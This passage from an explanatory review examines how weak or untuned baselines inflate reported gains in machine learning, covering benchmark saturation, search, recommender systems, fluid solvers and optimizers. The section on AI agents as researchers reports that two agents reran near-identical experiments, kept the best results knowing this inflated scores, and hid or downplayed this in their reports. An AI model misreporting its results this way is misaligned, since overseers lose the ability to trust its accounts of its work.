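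This correction requires knowing how many models people tried, including those they never published. Repeated use of one benchmark also influences which methods researchers keep using. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) compares this to overusing a validation set, since researchers gradually select techniques that suit that benchmark.

### Scores near the ceiling

When most test texts are easy, only a few can separate good models. Suppose that any competent classifier gets 96% of the 2,189 test stories in R8 right and that another 1.5% have wrong labels. Only the remaining 2.5%, or about 55 stories, would reveal differences in ability. A model that got 80% of those right would lead one that got 60% right by just half a percentage point.

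On R8, the single-word SVM, BERT-base and DeBERTa all scored 97% to 98% in the runs by Scherp and colleagues. These scores differ by less than the roughly 0.8 points an unpaired test would need to separate two models. BERT made about 43 mistakes and the SVM about 55, so even a paired test would find a significant difference only if both models misclassified at least 31 of the same documents.

This near-tie on R8 shows only that a word-count model is enough to sort those news stories, not that the models are equally capable. DeBERTa leads the same SVM by 8.5 points on ohsumed and 13.6 on MR.

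Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the top models are indistinguishable at a lower level, they call it stagnated, because a better method might still pull ahead. They measure how tightly the five best models cluster with the index

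S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of their difference. An index near 1 means the gap is tiny compared with the error. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7. Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to have a lower index. Keeping the test data private made no clear difference, but only four benchmarks did this.

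The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They replace the size of the test set with its square root so that very large test sets do not dominate the results. R8's 2,189 stories, for example, count as about 47. The five highest R8 scores listed by Scherp and colleagues run from 98.28% to 98.97%. This gives a saturation index of 0.92, which counts as very high, but with the ordinary standard error the index is 0.02, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the ordinary formula on their own benchmarks, only 18.3% stayed in the same category, although the order of the benchmarks changed little.

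Even with the ordinary standard error formula, R8 is a poor basis for ranking models. The gap between first and fifth place is almost exactly 1.96 standard errors, which would be borderline significant for two models chosen in advance. Because these two were picked from the top of about 50 published scores, the gap is weaker evidence of a real difference.

Collecting harder examples can restore some separation between models' scores, but it can also concentrate label errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined an image benchmark built from examples that earlier models had got wrong. About half of the best model's errors were on images without a correct label.

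### How often researchers report uncertainty

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences, mostly up to 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are also 40% to 60% too small, according to a finding by Messing cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

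The calculations are easy. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, uses decades-old methods to compare models item by item. But paired tests require each model's result on every text, and a published table of average scores does not contain those results. Card and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers release their fine-tuned models or that leaderboards publish every model's validation predictions, so that others can run the tests.

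## What neglected baselines imply for claims of progress

Researchers in several fields have found weak baselines behind published gains. The evidence mostly suggests that neglected baselines make reported gains too large, but that the best methods in a field can still improve. It gives less support to some researchers' conclusion that years of reported progress never happened.

### How a weak baseline inflates a gain

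A reported gain is a new method's score minus a baseline's score. The argument against reported gains is that researchers tend to give the baseline less care than their own method, and that more care would raise the baseline's score, so reported gains are larger than the real differences between methods.

The conclusion needs one more assumption, because more care would usually raise the new method's score too. Let A_new and A_base be the scores that the two methods would reach with thorough tuning and correct code, and let d_new and d_base be the amounts by which the reported scores fall short. Then

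reported gain = (A_new − A_base) + d_base − d_new

The reported gain is too large only when d_base is greater than d_new.

Both outcomes occur in text classification. The BERT baseline for the graph network GLTC fell 13 points short on ohsumed, more than GLTC's entire reported gain. In medical coding, the published comparison with the older convolutional network made CAML look worse than it was. For micro-F1 on the 50 most common codes, the formula gives −0.011 = 0.025 + 0.034 − 0.070, where CAML's shortfall (0.070) is larger than the older network's (0.034).

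Published gains would be too large on average even if researchers ran both methods with equal care, as long as they mostly published wins. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each score independently falls 0 or 4 points short of the method's best, with equal probability. The measured gain is −4 a quarter of the time, 0 half the time and +4 a quarter of the time, so it averages zero. If researchers publish only the wins, every published gain is 4 points, even though the true difference is zero. Luck with random seeds or test texts has the same effect.

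### Beating a baseline and moving the frontier

A field can advance even when new methods are compared with neglected baselines. Suppose a baseline scores 80 but would reach 84 with tuning, and the best earlier method scores 88 on the same test. If a new, fully tuned method scores 86, the reported gain is 6 points, but the gain over the tuned baseline is only 2, and the best available score is still 88. If the new method scores 90 instead, the reported gain is 10 and the gain over the tuned baseline is 6, but the best available score has risen by 2.

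Claims of progress therefore come in three kinds, which need different evidence:

- **One method beats another.** This requires similar care for both methods, so a neglected baseline undermines it directly.
- **The frontier has moved.** The frontier is the best score that any method has reached on a task. Showing that it moved requires the best earlier score on the same test. Neglect matters here only if researchers had also run the best earlier method badly.
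- **A particular idea moved the frontier.** This requires experiments that change one thing at a time. When S4's score on film reviews in the Long Range Arena rose by almost 11 points, the cause was a change of hyperparameters, since the design stayed the same.

Someone choosing a classifier mainly needs to know which systems currently perform best, but someone deciding which design to develop further needs to know what caused the improvement. Papers that compare one new system with one old one rarely establish the cause.

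### A decade of search research

Claims that one method beats another can accumulate for years without any improvement in the best results. *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) found this in information retrieval, the study of search engines. The survey collected results from papers at two major conferences, SIGIR from 1998 to 2008 and CIKM from 2004 to 2008. Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues put the number of papers at 108 in *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a short account of the survey.

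All the papers used document collections from TREC, the evaluation series that gave the TREC question dataset its name. Research groups had entered their search systems in the original evaluations, so later researchers could compare their own scores with those of the entrants. The usual measure was mean average precision, which averages the precision at the rank of each relevant document for a query, then averages the results over all queries. If a query's only two relevant documents appear at ranks 1 and 4, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average for that query is 0.75.

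Scores on the standard task of ranking documents for a new query showed no upward trend over the decade. Armstrong and colleagues report that the baselines were often worse than the median system in the original evaluations, and that only a handful of new results beat the best original automatic system. On one collection, Terrier, a free search program, scored 0.248, higher than all but four of the results published after its release in 2005.

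Many of the individual gains may have been real. But a technique can improve a poor search system and add nothing to a good one, because the good one already does the same thing in another way. Armstrong and colleagues therefore argue that even a statistically significant gain over a poor baseline should not be enough for publication.

The best original entry is hard to beat because it is the highest of many scores. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that later researchers had the advantage of knowing the queries and the right answers. A separate study by Armstrong, Moffat and Webber avoided the problem by running five public search systems, in 17 configurations, on nine collections from 1994 to 2005. Using these runs as a common reference, they found no overall improvement in either the median or the top entries over the period.

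Scores did keep rising after 2003 on one task, topic distillation, where a system has to find the key web pages on a broad subject. The papers came from the same two conferences, so a field can improve despite poor habits with baselines. Scores can also stay flat for reasons other than bad baselines, such as a task having little room left for improvement.

Lin (2018) argues that language-processing researchers are better protected against weak baselines than search researchers. They usually copy a table of earlier results into each new paper and add their own, which creates an informal leaderboard. This makes it hard to leave out a stronger earlier result, but it can also spread a score from an untuned model, as happened in medical coding.

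### Recommender systems

A recommender system predicts which items, such as films or articles, a person will choose next. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 papers from 2015 to 2018 that proposed neural networks for this task. They could reproduce only seven, and in six of those, simple methods often matched or beat the network.

The simplest method recommended the most popular items to everyone. Others looked for items similar to those a user had already chosen, or for users with similar histories. One of them measures the similarity of items i and j as

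s_ij = (r_i · r_j) / (‖r_i‖ ‖r_j‖ + h)

where r_i records which users chose item i and h is a hyperparameter. Suppose one user chose both of two items and nobody else chose either. With h = 0, their similarity is 1, the highest possible value, on the evidence of a single person. With h = 10 it falls to 1/11, or 0.09. Two items that the same 100 users chose still get 100/110, or 0.91. Without h, the method can fill its recommendations with coincidences. The inventors of one of the networks, CMN, had compared it with a version that left h out.

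Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried 35 settings of each simple method. On one dataset of product ratings, recommending the most popular items put the right item among the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for Collaborative Memory Networks (CMN), a neural method. The paper that introduced CMN did not include that baseline.

Two other networks, CDL and CVAE, show how a real improvement over an earlier method can fail to advance the state of the art. Both use the text of scientific articles to recommend more articles. CDL dates from 2015 and was a baseline for the later CVAE. The scores below are recall, the share of a user's held-out articles that appear in the recommended list.

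| Method | Top 50 | Top 100 | Top 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDL | 0.054 | 0.104 | 0.263 |
| CVAE | 0.077 | 0.155 | 0.360 |
| Nearest neighbours using choices and text | 0.184 | 0.278 | 0.449 |

CVAE clearly beats CDL, as claimed, but on this dataset an old kind of method beats both. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues call such cases "phantom progress" and blame them mainly on poorly chosen or poorly tuned baselines. Researchers who compare each new network only with earlier networks can keep improving on those networks without noticing that simpler methods do better.

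The seventh network, Mult-VAE, did improve slightly on the state of the art. It beat the simple methods by 10% to 20%, but SLIM, a linear model from 2011, came much closer. On Netflix film ratings, Mult-VAE's recall in the top 50 was 0.414 and SLIM's was 0.400, but the two were practically tied on the ranking measure both were tuned for (0.376 and 0.375).

*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural networks.

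People who set out to expose weak baselines can also make unfair comparisons. The first study tuned the simple methods but kept the inventors' settings for most of the networks, and it counted a network as beaten if any of several simple methods did better. The inventors had chosen those settings for the same datasets, which limits the unfairness. For SpectralCF, a network whose inventors reported only one group of settings, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues searched for better ones. Its recall in the top 20 was still only 0.184, compared with 0.185 for recommending the most popular items.

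### Solvers for fluid equations

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews research on neural networks for fluid simulation, where the reported gains are far larger. Engineers simulate fluids by solving partial differential equations with numerical methods that mathematicians have refined for decades. Neural networks are meant to approximate the solutions in less time. Of the 82 articles in the review that compared such a network's speed with a standard solver's, 76 reported that the network was faster.

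They judged each comparison by two rules. First, both methods must be equally accurate or take equal time, because a standard solver can run much faster on a coarser grid. Suppose a standard solver takes 100 seconds to reach an error of 0.1% but only one second to reach 2%, and a network reaches 2% in half a second. The network is 200 times as fast as the more accurate run, but only twice as fast at the same accuracy. Second, the standard solver must be an efficient one for the equation being solved.

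Of the 76 winning comparisons, 60 broke at least one rule, two were doubtful and 14 appeared fair. The fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains.

McGreivy and Hakim then re-ran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In nine, the new baseline was at least 100 times as fast as the old one, and in seven it beat the network. One network had been 24 times faster than its old baseline but was 10 times slower than the new one. Another had been about 1,000 times faster and was now 7 times faster, which is still a useful gain. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited articles on simple problems, so the share of reversals may be different in the rest of the field.

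McGreivy and Hakim also looked for results that researchers had left out. Physics-informed neural networks are popular, but specialists know they are slower than standard solvers for this kind of problem. In a random sample of 60 articles on the method, five (8%) mentioned its speed relative to standard solvers in the abstract. Among the 76 articles that reported a win, 61 (80%) mentioned relative speed there. Researchers in both groups were solving similar equations, so the most likely explanation is that they report speed when it favours their method. McGreivy and Hakim regard this as evidence of biased reporting, though not proof.

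### Optimizers for language models

Neglected baselines are also a problem in language model training. The usual optimizer is AdamW, a version of Adam that slightly shrinks the model's weights at each step (weight decay). Inventors of newer optimizers have often reported that theirs train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested these claims in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, using ten alternatives and four model sizes, from about 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

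Many of the inventors had taken AdamW's settings from a recipe based on GPT-3. Wen and colleagues showed that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters. A new optimizer could therefore appear to double the speed of training without being any better than AdamW with a tuned learning rate.

For a fair comparison, Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer, changing one setting at a time until no change helped noticeably. Sharing settings would not have been fair, because even similar optimizers need different ones. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for another optimizer, Lion. Wen and colleagues then calculated

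speedup = D_AdamW / D_new

where D_new is the amount of text on which the new optimizer trained the model and D_AdamW is the amount that AdamW would need to reach the same error. They estimated D_AdamW from a curve fitted to AdamW's results.

No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank as models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best were about 1.1 times as fast. This speedup no longer led to better results on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, where models trained with AdamW averaged 67.15% and those trained with Muon, a leading alternative, averaged 66.98%.

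Most of the published speedups were too large, but optimizers did improve for small models. Progress is less certain for larger ones. Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, was trained with a variant of Muon. Wen and colleagues did not train models with 7 billion parameters, but their extrapolation suggests that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at that size.

Carefully tuned comparisons can still disagree. In concurrent work, Semenov and colleagues found that Mars, a modified AdamW, did better than Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the reverse. Wen and colleagues trace most of this disagreement to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning with batches of up to 100,000 tokens on a few GPUs, whereas Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000 tokens on 128 Google chips. The "true difference" between two methods can thus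 depend on the hardware, and a single number may not be enough to describe it.

### AI agents as researchers

Researchers at Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could make genuine progress against a strong baseline (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). They gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way of training a language model after pre-training. The agents had to beat a good existing method. The researchers also compared the agents' results with SDPO, a recent technique by human researchers that neither model had seen.

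GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. At equal training time, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, and their working notes show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out of its report. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a method that is no better than the baseline will beat a single baseline run by about 1.5 points on average. So even with a strong baseline, a reported gain may not be real if the new method gets more runs.

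Newer models did better but had an advantage. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by building part of SDPO, which was probably in its training data. The test covers only one invention, and its scores may soon be out of date because AI agents are improving quickly. The reporting problem could matter for longer, because agents can produce far more experiments than people can check. Agents could also tune baselines far more thoroughly than most researchers do, if instructed to.

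### When a reported gain is still credible

Limited time and money explain much of the neglect of baselines. Wen and colleagues could not search every setting on their largest models, so they predicted the best settings from smaller ones. They checked the prediction with only one full search at 1.2 billion parameters, for AdamW. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues note that in recommender research, tuning a neural network can take days or weeks even on a small dataset. Choosing a strong baseline can also take expertise that machine learning researchers lack. McGreivy and Hakim say that even specialists struggle to predict which numerical solver will be fastest.

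These limits make neglect easier to excuse, but they do not correct the scores, and they make the direction of the error less certain. A new method that needs a lot of compute may get fewer tuning trials than a lighter baseline, and nobody yet knows which settings suit it. Readers who subtract a few points from every reported gain will then underrate some methods.

A gain is credible when it exceeds the amount by which its baseline could plausibly improve, and this amount varies enormously between fields. Tuning often changes a score by only a point or two, so BERT's ten-point lead over a single-word SVM on MR is convincing. But some baselines can improve far more. Kim's network gained 38 points on EUR-Lex once Chen and colleagues ran it properly, and some of the fluid solvers that appeared to be 1,000 times as fast as their baselines turned out to be slower than better baselines.

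Another defence is that rankings can be reliable even when scores are not. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist and author of a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he explains that statisticians recommend locking test data away, while machine learning researchers put it online and compete on it for years. By the statisticians' reasoning, benchmarks should have failed, but Hardt thinks they worked. According to daily.dev's summary of his preface, also titled *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he treats the ranking of models, rather than their absolute scores, as the real scientific product.

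The best-known evidence comes from image recognition. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* describes how Recht and colleagues built new test sets in 2019 for ImageNet, a benchmark on which researchers had competed for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models' ranking stayed almost the same.

This supports Hardt's view, but it does not solve the problem of neglected baselines. If a new test lowers every score by 12 points, the difference between two models stays the same. Tuning one model less carefully than the other changes that difference and can reverse their order. Rankings are most trustworthy when each team submits its own carefully tuned model, and least trustworthy when the inventor of one method runs all the others.

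Absolute scores can also make progress look smaller than it is. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) reports that physicists checked the questions and answer keys in several benchmarks. After they corrected errors and repaired or removed flawed questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on one benchmark and from 61.0% to 87.2% on another. Removing questions may account for part of the rise. But when the physicists reviewed answers that had been marked wrong, they found that most involved faults in the benchmark rather than in the model's physics.

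### Incentives and remedies

McGreivy and Hakim attribute biased reporting to good intentions and bad incentives. Researchers who want machine learning to help science are less interested in showing where it doesn't. Conferences and journals favour new ideas that work, so a paper with a weak baseline is more likely to be accepted and to receive more citations. Armstrong and colleagues faced the same obstacle in 2009, when they warned that stricter standards would make many papers of the time unpublishable.

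The easiest remedy is to report how much tuning each method received, since researchers already have the records of their own trials. This lets readers see when the winning method was tuned far more than the losing one, although it does not make the budgets equal. There is encouraging but indirect evidence that treating baselines carefully leads to more accurate claims. The paper introducing Soap, another optimizer, was one of the few to tune AdamW separately. It reported a speedup of 1.4 times, closer than the other claims to what Wen and colleagues measured. The smaller gains in the fair comparisons of fluid solvers also suggest this.

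Even with a tuned baseline, a comparison can mislead if the set-up is unusual. The paper that introduced the optimizer Sophia tuned AdamW's learning rate, but the software it used did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW work best at an unusually low rate. With proper shuffling, Wen and colleagues found no significant advantage for Sophia on models with fewer than 500 million parameters.

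Journals and conferences could also require a simple baseline. In text classification this would take very little work, and it would have exposed the poor BERT runs in the GLTC comparison. But a requirement does not ensure that researchers run the baseline well. The word-count model in the gzip paper, for example, was weak. In fields where a good baseline takes specialist knowledge, McGreivy and Hakim recommend that researchers work with specialists and explain in the paper why they chose that baseline. They also think that reviewers should reject papers for unfair comparisons, but not for failing to beat a baseline. If reviewers did reject papers for that, requiring strong baselines would give researchers another reason to hide results in which the baseline wins.

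Independent re-runs provide the best evidence, but they take a lot of work. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues wrote to researchers whose papers lacked code or data and waited 30 days for replies, yet could reproduce only 7 of 18 papers. Re-runs have reliably exposed weak baselines, but there is less evidence that they change how researchers work. Nine years after the survey of search research, Lin was still criticizing the field for choosing weak baselines. In 2020, the benchmark *Descending through a Crowded Valley* found that unequal tuning could explain most of the claimed advantages of new optimizers. Five years later, Wen and colleagues wrote that fair tuning was still the exception.

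Shared records of results could make each re-run more useful. Armstrong and colleagues built a website, evaluatIR.org, where researchers could compare a new search system with a large collection of earlier results. They expected researchers to be reluctant to use it, because few new methods would look competitive with established systems.

McGreivy and Hakim propose a more drastic change, registered reports. Reviewers judge the question and the planned experiments before anyone has results, and the journal promises to publish whatever the experiments show. This removes the incentive to weaken a baseline and lets reviewers demand a better one while it is still easy to add. The format suits a planned comparison better than the invention of a new method, which usually involves changing the plan many times. McGreivy and Hakim also suggest that funders set problems that no existing method can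 solve, which leaves no baseline to neglect, and define clear tests of success, as the CASP competition did for predicting the shapes of proteins.

When money for re-runs is limited, retuning the baselines that many researchers copy is most useful. Liu and colleagues' tuning of CAML changed how 13 later results should be interpreted, whereas retuning the baseline of a paper that nobody has built on would correct only that paper.
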